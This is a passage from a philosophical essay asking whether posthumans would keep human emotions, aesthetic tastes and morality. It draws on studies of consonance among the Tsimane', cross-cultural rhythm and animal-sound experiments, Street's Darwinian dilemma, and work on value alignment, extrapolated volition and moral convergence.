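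If Simon is right, choosing correctly is not enough, because pain also has to interrupt what someone is doing. People leave a pleasant party for a better one, but not as fast as they pull a hand off a hot stove. For Pearce's posthumans, a drop in pleasure from 7 to 1 would have to get their attention just as quickly without hurting. A different kind of brain might be able to do this, but no human brain is known to.

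Pearce also denies that happiness would make people inactive. He distinguishes his proposal from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's reward system stimulate themselves for days and neglect food and sleep. He points out that raised dopamine often makes people more motivated, and that some people are cheerful nearly all the time without being ill. He also cites tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s who became exceptionally happy on the drug iproniazid, though most had not been depressed. These examples suggest that people can function well at a higher average mood, but they don't show that people could do without pain. Pearce also describes how euphoria in bipolar disorder can turn into delusion and recklessness.

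### Kept or replaced?

Whether such minds would have kept human emotions depends on why we value those emotions. Most people value fear as a means to safety. If a posthuman stayed just as safe through calm vigilance, few of us would think she had lost anything important, and much the same is true of the pain of a burn. But people want love for its own sake, as we saw with the father and his daughter. A posthuman could lose an emotion of this kind even if something else performed all its functions.

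Grief falls between the two. A mother in Pearce's future whose son has died might arrange the funeral, keep his photographs and think of him every day, while her mood falls from 9 to 6, which is still better than the best day of most human lives. Pearce would see no loss in this, and he predicts that our descendants may think it cruel to deliberately re-create our present range of feelings. Yet some bereaved parents today would refuse a pill that took away the pain, because they feel the pain is part of loving their child. If they are right, the mother's happiness means she no longer loves her son quite as a human parent would. But the pain may be only a side effect of love in brains like ours, in which case she has kept everything about her love that was worth keeping.

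## Would posthumans find the same things beautiful?

Posthumans could lose interest in our songs and paintings but love other things for the same reasons we love these. Whether this would happen depends on where taste comes from.

### Where taste comes from

Evolutionary accounts start from what our ancestors needed. In *The Art Instinct* (2009), the philosopher Denis Dutton connects our tastes to the landscapes and social lives of early humans. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller emphasises sexual selection, arguing that people made music, jokes and ornaments partly to attract mates. On the evolutionary view, a green valley with a river looks good to us because our ancestors did well in such places, and it would not be beautiful to every possible mind. Melting Asphalt's *A Natural History of Beauty* considers defining beauty as whatever triggers good feelings in a creature that has evolved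 or learned what to approach, a definition under which a dung beetle could be right to find dung beautiful.

If these accounts are right, a mind that never needed water, shelter or a mate would have no reason to share our tastes. Enhanced humans and uploads would start with our tastes and might keep them for a long time, just as people who have always lived in cities still enjoy the view from a hill. But nothing would maintain them any longer, so they could fade through editing or competition.

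The physicist David Deutsch thinks that some beauty is objective. OnFiction (2012) summarises his argument, from a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* called "Why are Flowers Beautiful?". Insects have a reason to like flowers, which feed them. Humans get no such benefit and share no knowledge with insects, yet we quite reliably find flowers beautiful. Deutsch denies that inborn preferences for certain colours explain this. He argues that a flower needs a signal that insects will recognise and that other plants cannot easily forge. Because plants and insects had no common taste, the best signals met a standard of beauty independent of both. If he is right, posthumans could discover the same standard, much as they could discover the same prime numbers.

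In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) argues that of several comparable things, an observer finds most beautiful the one it can describe most briefly, given what it already knows. A mathematician enjoys a short proof for this reason. Someone who remembers each face by how it differs from a stored average will prefer faces close to that average. Schmidhuber thinks this is also why many people like faces similar to their own, which they see every day in the mirror. For the same reason, a posthuman who had spent a century in a body with six limbs might come to find human bodies odd.

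The three accounts make different predictions about a rose:

| | Evolutionary accounts | Deutsch | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would an upload go on liking roses? | Yes, until editing or competition removed the taste | Yes, if she could still judge beauty | She might still find them beautiful, but they would stop interesting her once she had learned their patterns |
| Would an artificial mind like roses? | Only if design or training gave it the taste | Yes, if it could judge beauty at all | It would at first, if it had something to learn from them |

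### Counting the interest in a melody

Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. A thing is interesting only while the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly. Let $L_t$ be the number of bits an observer needs to store something at time $t$. The interest it yields in the next step is the number of bits saved:

$$I_t = L_t - L_{t+1}$$

Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to store a melody when she first hears it. She then notices that the second half repeats the first half in a different key, so she needs only 700 bits. The 300 bits she saved measure how much the melody interested her. If she spots a smaller pattern the next day and gets down to 650, she gains another 50 bits of interest. After that she gains no more unless she finds something new.

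A more capable mind might recognise the repetition immediately and store the melody in 700 bits. It would not get the 300 bits of interest, because it had nothing to learn. It would be bored by a melody the human listener loves, even though both have the same principle of taste.

Schmidhuber gives two examples of data that are boring because an observer can learn little or nothing from them. A camera left in the dark records something so regular that there is soon nothing more to learn. A screen of random white noise is always new, but it has no pattern that would allow it to be stored more compactly. Interesting data lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on the observer. A fugue could sound almost like noise to a small child, absorb an adult, and be too predictable to interest a posthuman.

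The total interest in any one work is also limited. The savings at each step add up to the difference between the first length and the last, so if the shortest possible description of the melody is 600 bits, our listener can never get more than 400 bits of interest from it. Learning one work also leaves less interest in others of the same style. Suppose 1,000 melodies all follow the rule she learned from the first one, and each of the others contains only 20 bits of pattern of its own. Together they yield 300 + 999 × 20 = 20,280 bits of interest, whereas 1,000 unrelated melodies could yield 300,000. A mind that learned quickly could therefore exhaust a style long before it had heard every piece in it, and might exhaust all human art in the same way.

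A posthuman could never be quite sure that it had found every pattern in a work. Schmidhuber points out that no general method finds the shortest description of any given data, so an unnoticed pattern might remain. But his theory also predicts that a mind will give up on something once the effort of finding more patterns in it exceeds the likely savings. A posthuman might conclude that Beethoven's quartets probably contained a few more patterns to discover, but that other things contained far more.

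A posthuman who lost interest in the quartets could still find them beautiful. In Schmidhuber's terms, a mind that could store them in very few bits would find them extremely beautiful but completely uninteresting. Bostrom's posthuman listener, to whom Mozart sounds like lift music, may be in roughly this position.

Schmidhuber says that the theory does not cover the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that reminds someone of their first kiss. Much of what people love about music seems to come from such associations. A couple who have played the same song on every anniversary for 40 years have presumably stopped learning anything from it. An upload could continue to enjoy such a song for as long as she kept the associated memory and still cared about it.

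### Do flowers show that beauty is objective?

Deutsch's argument works only if flowers and insects could not have developed a reliable signal without an objective standard, and other explanations assume less. A biologist who studied how bumblebees forage in Maine suggests in Natural History that flowers look as they do because they compete with their neighbours. If two species that bloom together looked alike, bees would waste pollen by carrying it from one to the other, so each species gains by looking different. This would explain why flowers are so varied and conspicuous, but not why humans like them.

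People may like flowers because they are easy to perceive. A signal works better if a small brain can detect it quickly and remember it, which favours simple, regular and repeated shapes. Human brains also process these shapes easily. Deutsch could reply that this is what he means by an objective standard, since any mind that perceives and remembers would benefit from regularity. But then his view would predict much the same as Schmidhuber's, and a posthuman who found a rose easy to process might also find it dull.

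Some flowers attract flies by smelling like rotting meat, and hardly any human finds the smell beautiful. These flowers exploit a taste that flies already had and didn't have to evolve a signal that both sides could recognise, so they are not a clear counterexample. But they do show that communication between species doesn't always lead to beauty as we understand it. Many flowers also have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and we cannot, so we admire only part of their signal.

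### The chords that Amazonian villagers did not mind

If some beauty is objective, people everywhere should tend to recognise it. Musical harmony looked like a good candidate for such beauty. Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or *consonant*, and others unpleasant, or *dissonant*. Consonant notes tend to have frequencies in simple ratios, such as 3:2 for a perfect fifth, and thinkers since the ancient Greeks have tried to explain their appeal.

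McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, tested this with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian rainforest. Tsimane' music has no harmony or group performance, and the first village the researchers visited had no electricity and could be reached only by canoe. The researchers asked 64 villagers to rate the pleasantness of sounds on a four-point scale. They did the same with 24 people in Bolivia's capital, 26 in a small Bolivian town, and 48 in the United States.

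The Americans strongly preferred consonant chords, and those who played an instrument had the strongest preference. The Bolivian city and town dwellers had a weaker preference. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant, whether the notes were synthesised or sung.

McDermott and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the Tsimane' indifference to dissonance. The Tsimane' understood the task, because they preferred laughter to gasps about as much as everybody else did. They could also hear the relevant difference. In a second study, 49 Tsimane' judged whether they were hearing one sound or two, and did much better than chance when the only clue was that some frequencies no longer fitted the simple ratios. Even those who did best didn't mind dissonance. The researchers also made harmonies out of recordings of Tsimane' songs. The American listeners, who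 had never heard this music, preferred the consonant versions, but the Tsimane' did not.

*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians* similarly found that Tsimane' and American listeners both tended to hear two consonant notes as a single sound, but only the Americans preferred them. Two minds can therefore perceive a pattern in much the same way and still disagree about whether it is beautiful. This is a problem for any account that derives taste from perception alone, including the simplest reading of Schmidhuber's.

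The researchers concluded that the preference for consonance is unlikely to be innate. *Music perception*, a reply to their study, objects that five populations are too few to support this conclusion and that an innate bias need not appear in every culture. The objection has some force, because experience could suppress an inborn preference as well as create one. Other comparisons are mixed. The review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* reports that Japanese listeners judge consonance much as Western listeners do, while Indian listeners judge it quite differently.

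Roads, phones and churches have since reached many Tsimane' villages, which allowed a further test. McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, asked 107 villagers 16 questions about topics such as schooling, trips to town and the hymns they knew, and divided them into two groups by their scores. The 55 villagers with more outside contact slightly preferred consonance, and the 52 with less contact had no detectable preference. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in a related test with single tones, not for pairs of notes or chords, so this comparison alone is not strong evidence that exposure creates the taste. Tsimane' who had moved to a nearby town had a clearer preference for consonance, which makes exposure the most plausible explanation, though people who move to town may differ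 from their neighbours in other ways.

### Rhythms that every group shared

Rhythm gives more support to the idea of a common human taste, or at least a common starting point for one. Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, tested 39 groups of people in 15 countries, including Malian dancers, Bulgarian folk musicians, American students and the Tsimane'. Each person heard a repeating pattern of three clicks with random gaps between them, and tapped along. The computer then played the person's tapping back as the next pattern, for five rounds in all. Small errors accumulated, as in the game of telephone, and moved each rhythm towards those the person found most natural.

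In every group, the tapping drifted towards rhythms whose gaps form simple whole-number ratios. Three equal gaps (1:1:1) and two short gaps followed by one twice as long (1:1:2) were common everywhere. The other rhythms people favoured depended on local music. The rhythm 3:3:2 was strong among musicians and dancers in African and Afro-diasporic traditions, and 2:2:3 was strong among traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana. Drummers in Mali even had a category for 7:2:3, which they recognised as the rhythm of a popular dance called Maraka.

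The experiment measured how people represent rhythms, not which ones they enjoy, and after the Tsimane' results we should not assume that the two go together. Still, it suggests how posthuman rhythms might differ. Jacoby and colleagues think that a small set of simple categories makes music easier to remember and helps songs survive as people pass them on. Minds that remembered sound perfectly would not need this help. They could tell a gap of 500 milliseconds from one of 507, and might care about the difference. But simple ratios would still take fewer bits to store, so if Schmidhuber is right, even these minds would notice something special about them.

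Jacoby and colleagues mention that regular body movement could also favour simple rhythmic ratios when people make music. If so, an artificial mind that had never walked, drummed or danced would have one less reason to prefer an even beat.

### Humans and frogs

Darwin suspected that some animals find much the same things beautiful as we do. *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals* (James, Woolley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species of frogs, birds, insects and mammals. Earlier researchers had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred. For example, a male túngara frog can make a simple call or add a flourish to it, and females choose the more elaborate call about 84% of the time. In an online game, 4,196 people said which sound in each pair they liked more.

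If humans and animals had nothing in common, people would agree with the animals half the time. The actual figures were slightly higher, and they rose when the animals themselves had stronger preferences:

| Pairs of sounds | How often people agreed with the animals |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.0% |
| Pairs where animals preferred one sound by at least 2 to 1 | 56.4% |
| Pairs where animals preferred one sound by at least 3 to 1 | 59.5% |

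These percentages look small partly because people were not very consistent. When someone heard the same pair twice, they made the same choice only 63% of the time. If a person picks her favourite of two sounds with probability $p$ each time, she repeats her choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.63 when $p$ is about 0.75. So, as a rough estimate, even listeners who shared the animals' tastes completely would have agreed with them only about 75% of the time. Compared with that, 59.5% is a modest but real overlap.

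Humans and animals also clearly disagreed about some sounds. People preferred the songs of zebra finches that had grown up without a tutor, while the finches preferred the songs of birds that had learned properly. Perhaps finches hear mistakes in the untutored songs that humans don't know how to notice. James and colleagues also found no single feature of the sounds, such as pitch or duration, that predicted the choices of both humans and animals. Birdwatchers and expert musicians agreed with the animals no more than other people did. Tamra Mendelson, a biologist who studies the evolution of beauty and did not take part in the research, told a radio programme carried by WKAR (2026) that humans and animals often do not like the same things.

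James and colleagues recruited people online, which may make human taste look more uniform than it is. Jacoby and colleagues found that online participants and university students in different countries had much more similar rhythms than other people in those countries did, probably because they hear much of the same music. James and colleagues' results may therefore not apply to the Tsimane'.

### Could a mind without ears share our taste?

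All the listeners in these studies are animals that evolved on Earth. Their agreement could reflect a standard of beauty that holds for every mind, but it could equally reflect common ancestry or similar traits that evolved separately under similar pressures. James and colleagues favour a biological explanation, in which shared biases in how animals process sound shape their preferences. They found no significant difference in agreement between insects, frogs, birds and mammals, which might suggest that agreement doesn't require close kinship. But with only 16 species, they could easily have missed a difference.

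Even the most widespread dislike in these experiments might not be shared by all minds. Every group that McDermott and McPherson-McNato tested, including the most isolated Tsimane', preferred smooth sounds to rough ones. Roughness is the harsh beating we hear when two tones are very close in frequency, and it arises largely because the inner ear cannot separate them. When the researchers played one tone to each ear, most of the roughness disappeared. An upload with a slightly more precise simulated ear might never hear roughness, and so might lose the dislike.

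The preference for consonance might be easier to pass on, even though fewer people have it. If people acquire it by hearing a lot of harmony, a very different mind might acquire it the same way. We can therefore infer little about whether posthumans would have a taste from whether it is universal among humans. We need to know what causes the taste and whether that cause would still apply to posthumans.

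The Tsimane' have the same kind of ears and brains as Americans and can hear the same difference between chords, yet they don't share the Americans' liking for consonance. So a similar body doesn't guarantee similar taste. We can't yet tell whether similar taste requires a similar body, because nobody has met a mind that shares neither our ancestry nor our culture.

### Which minds could enjoy what?

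In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) try to describe enjoyment without assuming a human body. They imagine listing every possible mind and every possible piece of information, and define a function, fun(mind, information), that is true if that mind would have fun processing that information. A mind can have fun only with information it is able to understand, and it can do so in two ways. *Novelty fun* comes from information the mind has never understood before, as when a biologist discovers a new beetle. *Process fun* comes from working something out, even if the result is already familiar. Their example is Euler, who knew from Euclid that there are infinitely many prime numbers but could still enjoy finding a different proof.

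Posthumans might return to human art for process fun. Someone who visits the same painting every year may see it differently each time because her mood has changed. A posthuman who had learned every pattern within a Bach fugue might likewise enjoy working out what the fugue had in common with birdsong, or with music for a sense that humans lack. But Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect enhanced minds to lose some process fun as old challenges become trivial, and to gain novelty fun because they would live longer and understand more. They also mention the idea of an upload moving into a body that could swim in Jupiter's atmosphere and see colours beyond the visible spectrum.

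Ziesche and Yampolskiy's formula is flawed because it counts *any* new information that a mind can understand as fun. By this standard, reading an unfamiliar telephone directory would be fun, although they say elsewhere that many new things are boring. Schmidhuber's theory handles this case better, because a directory is new but teaches the reader almost no patterns. The flaw also weakens their case that posthumans won't run out of things to enjoy, since an infinite supply of information might consist mostly of information as dull as a directory. They accept that they cannot prove that any mind has an infinite supply of fun.

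Their framework also allows for a mind that never has fun, whatever it learns, and one that always has fun, even while washing dishes without a break. Both might make discoveries and solve problems as well as we do, so we could not infer from a posthuman's achievements that it found anything beautiful.

### What would probably last

A liking for patterns that are neither obvious nor random is the taste most likely to last. Any mind with limited memory and computing power benefits from finding such patterns, even if it has a different kind of body and is unrelated to ours. It is less certain that such a mind would enjoy them. As with boredom, it might search for patterns only when this served its other goals, and feel nothing when it found one. Enhanced humans and uploads are more likely to keep the enjoyment because they would begin with it.

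A preference for simple rhythms is also fairly likely to last, at least in minds that still make music with something like a body. I think tastes that depend on a particular kind of body or particular circumstances are less likely to last, such as the dislike of rough sounds, the appeal of a human face, or the attraction of a sheltered valley. Posthumans' taste in harmony would probably depend on the music they grew up with, as ours seems to.

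Even if posthumans still liked patterns, they might keep only a small part of what people now get from art. A posthuman absorbed by hidden regularities in the flow of data between computers would fit Schmidhuber's theory as well as any concertgoer does. But a woman who sings in a choir also enjoys breathing in time with her friends, remembers her father singing the same hymn, and hopes that someone in the audience will cry. A posthuman that got none of this from its data would share only one of her reasons for loving music.

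## Would better reasoning lead posthumans to a morality we would recognise?

A posthuman who finds our music dull is not making a mistake, but many people would think that one who saw nothing wrong with torture had missed something true, much as if she had made an arithmetic mistake. If moral errors are like that, better reasoners should make fewer of them, and beings who start with different values but reason well should gradually come to agree. This agreement is called *moral convergence*.

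### Why better reasoners might agree

Two civilisations that had never met could both discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because it is true and can be proved. Derek Parfit hoped that ethics was similar. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral traditions support the same principles. The first is based on laws that everyone could will, the second on rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and the third on rules with the best consequences. Parfit compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

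Following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that reason requires us to count everyone's good equally. They trust a moral intuition if it still seems self-evident after careful thought, other careful thinkers agree, and it can't be explained away as a product of evolution or another process unrelated to truth. Favouring one's own family fails the last condition, since natural selection favours people who do it. They think equal concern for strangers passes, because it does little to help anyone pass on their genes.

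Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Some philosophical problems may also be too hard for us. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. A much better reasoner might settle questions that have divided humans for thousands of years.

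### Three ways to fail

An upload might copy herself every morning, put the copy to work for the day, and delete it every evening, though the copy would rather go on living. Better reasoning would make her stop only if there is a truth about whether she is wronging the copy, she finds it, and it moves her to stop even though the copies make her rich.

The orthogonality thesis denies only that knowing moral truths must lead an agent to act on them. Bostrom's sand-counting machine could know every moral truth and continue counting sand.

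*Internalists* about moral motivation think that believing an act is wrong always gives you some motive to avoid it, while *externalists* think you could sincerely believe it and not care. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that neither view guarantees good behaviour in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future. If externalists are right, the upload may learn that she is wronging her copies and carry on. If internalists are right, she may avoid learning it, as people sometimes avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity.

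Even if all three steps succeeded, the result might not look like our morality. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner who, after countless years of reflection, might be unable to justify giving the partner's interests any special importance. If Singer and de Lazari-Radek are right about impartiality, posthumans who applied it fully in their private lives might all agree, be correct, and seem cold to us. An upload might also keep a recognisably human morality without any convergence, just because she started with it and never changed her mind.

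### People reared like bees

Charles Darwin doubted that every intelligent social animal would arrive at our morality. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined people reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin believed that such creatures would still have a conscience, but it would approve of these killings.

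In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street developed this kind of thought into one of the best-known arguments against *moral realism*. She defines realism about value as the view that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, hold independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Across cultures and centuries, people tend to think they should protect their own lives, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures who believed the opposite would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young, and so left few descendants.

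Street thinks natural selection influenced our moral judgements indirectly. It acted on simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and these tendencies later shaped what humans judged to be right. Nobody, on her view, inherits a full moral judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you". If we had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt called upon to kill other men's babies, and women might not have held it against them. Street admits that the biological details are speculative, but her argument depends only on the outline.

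A realist then has to explain how the pressures of natural selection relate to the independent truths about value. Street argues that both possible answers fail.

If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, expecting it to have given us true values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive by luck, but probably not. Most of our moral beliefs would then likely be false, which few moral realists want to accept.

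A realist may reply that humans can correct their values through reflection, as they have done for thousands of years. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But we can only test some value judgements against others, together with the facts. If all these judgements came from a process unrelated to the truth, the ones we rely on when we reflect are as unreliable as the ones we are trying to correct.

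**There is a relation, because evolution favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths.** Street calls this the *tracking account*. As a scientific hypothesis, it must compete with others, and she thinks it loses to the *adaptive link account*. A Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect because plants that did so flourished. Similarly, the feeling that we should help those who have helped us connects a situation with a useful response, and it does this equally well whether or not there is a moral truth behind it. Street considers this account clearer and more informative than the tracking account, and it is simpler because it doesn't need independent moral truths.

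Street concludes that we should give up realism. She holds that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of valuers, so it is no surprise that our values roughly match the truth about what is valuable.

If Street is right, posthumans who reasoned perfectly could still disagree about morality without any of them being mistaken. Her argument is also a problem for realists, because a posthuman has to start reasoning from some values, whether inherited from humans or given to it by its designers. If those values have nothing to do with moral truth, greater intelligence will help it work out their consequences faster but won't reveal that they are wrong.

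### How realists answer

Realists have attacked both sides of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed, so the relation is less implausible than most people assume. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false. Either way, Darwin's theory would give them no new reason to worry about how we know moral truths.

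Another reply is that a single fact might explain both our beliefs and their accuracy. If survival is usually good, then natural selection led our ancestors to value things that were in fact good by making them value whatever helped them survive, even though goodness itself played no part in selection. The match between our values and the truth would then be less of a coincidence. But this reply assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs Street says we have no independent reason to trust. Realists can answer that nobody could defend any belief without assuming something.

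A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out another common objection. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to *believe* something. If Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it seems to defeat realism about reasons for belief as well. Whether fossils give us a reason to believe in dinosaurs would then depend on our attitudes, a conclusion many philosophers find absurd. The objection shows that Street's argument may prove too much, but not where it goes wrong.

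The most important reply for posthumans may be about pain. Some realists say that moral truths must be independent of our beliefs and judgements but can depend on our feelings. Agony could then be bad because of how the sufferer responds to it, whatever anyone thinks about it. If so, any mind that could suffer would have direct evidence of at least one moral truth, however strange its history. A mind that had never felt anything unpleasant, such as one of Pearce's blissful posthumans, would have to learn this truth from others or from old records.

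De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to discredit partiality but not impartiality, and this selective use is hard to defend. Impartial rules could have helped large groups to cooperate, in which case evolution, or at least culture, would help explain those rules too. If the best explanation of our concern for strangers also makes no mention of moral truth, their own test counts against that concern as well.

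### Which values should we pass on?

*Evolutionary debunking* arguments would affect what humans hand on to artificial minds. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the general idea with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like this pill.

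An argument that debunked all our values would leave the designers of an AI with no basis for choosing its values. Telling it to follow the true morality, whatever that is, would not help, because the decision to give that instruction would rest on one of the debunked values. Dale and Saad find arguments against particular values more plausible. For example, humans may turn out to be biased against digital minds because our moral attitudes evolved to favour the kinds of partners our ancestors could usefully cooperate with. That would be a reason not to pass the bias on to AIs, and perhaps to count the preferences of digital minds when deciding which values AIs should have.

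An AI could also come across debunking arguments by itself. Dale and Saad consider several ways to prepare it and find a danger in each:

- If designers try to hide the arguments, a capable AI will probably find them anyway. It may also infer that somebody suppressed them because they were good.
- If designers train it to accept every such argument, it may soon abandon values that were worth keeping.
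- If they train it to accept only some, it may draw the line in the wrong place. An AI that learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species might go on to reject caring more about friends and family.

They conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little. A powerful AI that wrongly kept an old value might correct the mistake later, but one that wrongly dropped its concern for human life might leave nobody to correct it.

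Dale and Saad themselves propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that persuaded the utilitarian member might not persuade the defender of common-sense morality. To test such a parliament, researchers could give it fabricated evidence that we evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. They would then ask it to vote on killing a person, who would not really exist, in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules required consensus, a single vote against the killing would be enough for the parliament to pass the test. Dale and Saad accept that the approach is less attractive where doing nothing is also dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

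The caution that makes such a parliament slow to give up good values would make it equally slow to give up bad ones. If it had existed in 1750, it might have defended slavery for a long time.

### Asking what we would want if we were wiser

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed another target, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. He wanted a powerful AI to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act on that rather than on its designers' moral theory or people's present wishes.

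He illustrates the basic idea with a man choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The man wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who wanted to help him would give him box B. The full proposal extends this reasoning to mistakes about what is worth wanting.

"Extrapolated" refers to this process of idealisation, and "coherent" means that the AI should act where people's idealised wishes agree. Yudkowsky warned that the predicted wishes might vary too much to give a definite answer, contradict one another, or be so far from our present views that nobody could explain them to us. He thought it should take less agreement to prevent an action than to bring it about.

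The proposal is a collective version of the endorsement test we applied to the enhanced listener. It doesn't require moral realism, because it is based on what humans would come to want, not on what is good independently of them. But it does require that people would come to want similar things after reflection, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that they would.

First, people would have to agree on many details to reach the same morality. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. The two still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures can feel it, and which of countless possible experiences are best, including many that no human has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there is no fact about which experiences are best, agreement would be as unlikely as two people picking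 the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

Second, there are many ways to idealise someone. Two sisters may both love animals and hate cruelty, but one trusts simple principles and changes her feelings to fit them, while the other trusts strong feelings and makes exceptions to her principles. After a thousand years, the first might want to redesign nature so that no animal eats another, and the second might want to leave it alone. Neither has necessarily made an error of fact or logic, and each may have reflected exactly as she wished.

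Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of reflection as a random walk that everyone starts from the same place. The expected distance between two walkers then grows with the square root of time, so it is about ten times as large after a hundred times as long. People's broad agreement now may therefore show only that they have not yet gone very far in their reflection.

This model leaves out any pull towards the truth, which is exactly what a believer in convergence expects. A simple calculation shows how much difference that would make. Suppose that two views lie on a line and each moves one unit left or right at random at every step. After 10,000 steps, the typical distance between them is $\sqrt{2\times 10{,}000}$, or about 141 units. Now suppose that at each step good arguments also move each view 2% of the way towards the truth. The distance settles at about

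$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-0.98^2}}\approx 7 \text{ units}$$

and stays there, however long the reflection lasts. Even a weak pull wins in the end, so a great deal depends on whether there is one.

Yudkowsky's proposal could still work if people's values diverged somewhat, since the AI would act only on the wishes they shared. If idealised humans agreed on preventing disease and torture but on little else, the AI could prevent those and leave other matters undecided. But people who hoped the proposal would lead to the best possible future would be disappointed.

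### Widespread, accurate and motivating

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power will converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires people to want whatever turns out to be best, not just particular things they already like, such as helping the poor. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many very different futures would be nearly as good as the best, disagreement would matter much less.

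They take little comfort from people's present agreement about values. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but largely because these help with almost any goal. A person who cares only about pleasure and one who cares only about satisfied preferences can both support a new hospital today. With enough technology, the first might want to turn people into blissful beings with hardly any preferences left, and the second would see this as a disaster.

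Their main argument is that convergence is doubtful whichever theory of morality is correct. They compare realism with *subjectivism*, on which what is good depends on what a person prefers or would prefer after reflection:

| | If realism is true | If subjectivism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Would good reasoners agree? | More likely, because there is one truth to find | Less likely, because each starts from different preferences |
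| Would their conclusions move them? | Less likely, because the truth may be far from what they want | More likely, because the conclusions come from what they want |
| Would we recognise the result? | Perhaps not, since it might seem weird or alien | More likely in those who began close to us and didn't change much |

Brilliant AI advisers might not improve posthumans' moral views. Politicians today usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether the aims are right. Posthumans could do the same. Many people would also see no reason to obey a version of themselves that had reflected for a million years, because they would regard it as a stranger.

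Great wealth might make posthumans more generous, because most selfish wants are easier to satisfy than the wish to do good on a large scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this seriously but note that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants also have no limit. For example, a posthuman might want to collect as many galaxies as possible.

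Moorhouse and MacAskill find the common intermediate view, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, less plausible than either extreme. Shared human preferences seem too vague to bring all humans to the same precise view. Anything strong enough to do so, such as arguments that any good reasoner would accept, would probably bring other minds to it too. If they are right, a posthuman's human ancestry may affect the conclusions it reaches on reflection less than one would expect. Ancestry could still affect which rough values a posthuman keeps, and these may be all we need to recognise its morality.

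### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree may still be able to give each other most of what they want. Suppose most posthumans want a pleasant, fairly traditional society, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would then get a future it considered nearly perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial convergence followed by trade is the most likely route to a very good future.

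Trade works best between people who want different things. An environmentalist and a worshipper can easily make a deal, while two worshippers who each want every temple dedicated to their own god would find it hard. Trade is hardest among people who each want to fill as much of the universe as possible with one thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common in this group as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would still make up only about 1% of those competing for the distant galaxies, and they might not agree with each other.

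A sizeable minority could still protect part of our morality. If most posthumans didn't care how anyone treated digital minds, and treating them well cost little, those who did care could pay the others to treat them well.

Threats could ruin all this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Even if he pays, he will probably wish that she had never been involved. Moorhouse and MacAskill work out what happens if people carry out threats using 1% of all resources, and the other 99% goes to good things:

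| How much bad things count | Total value (100 = everything used for good) |
|---|---|
| As much as good things | 99 − 1 = 98 |
| 100 times as much | 99 − 100 = −1 |

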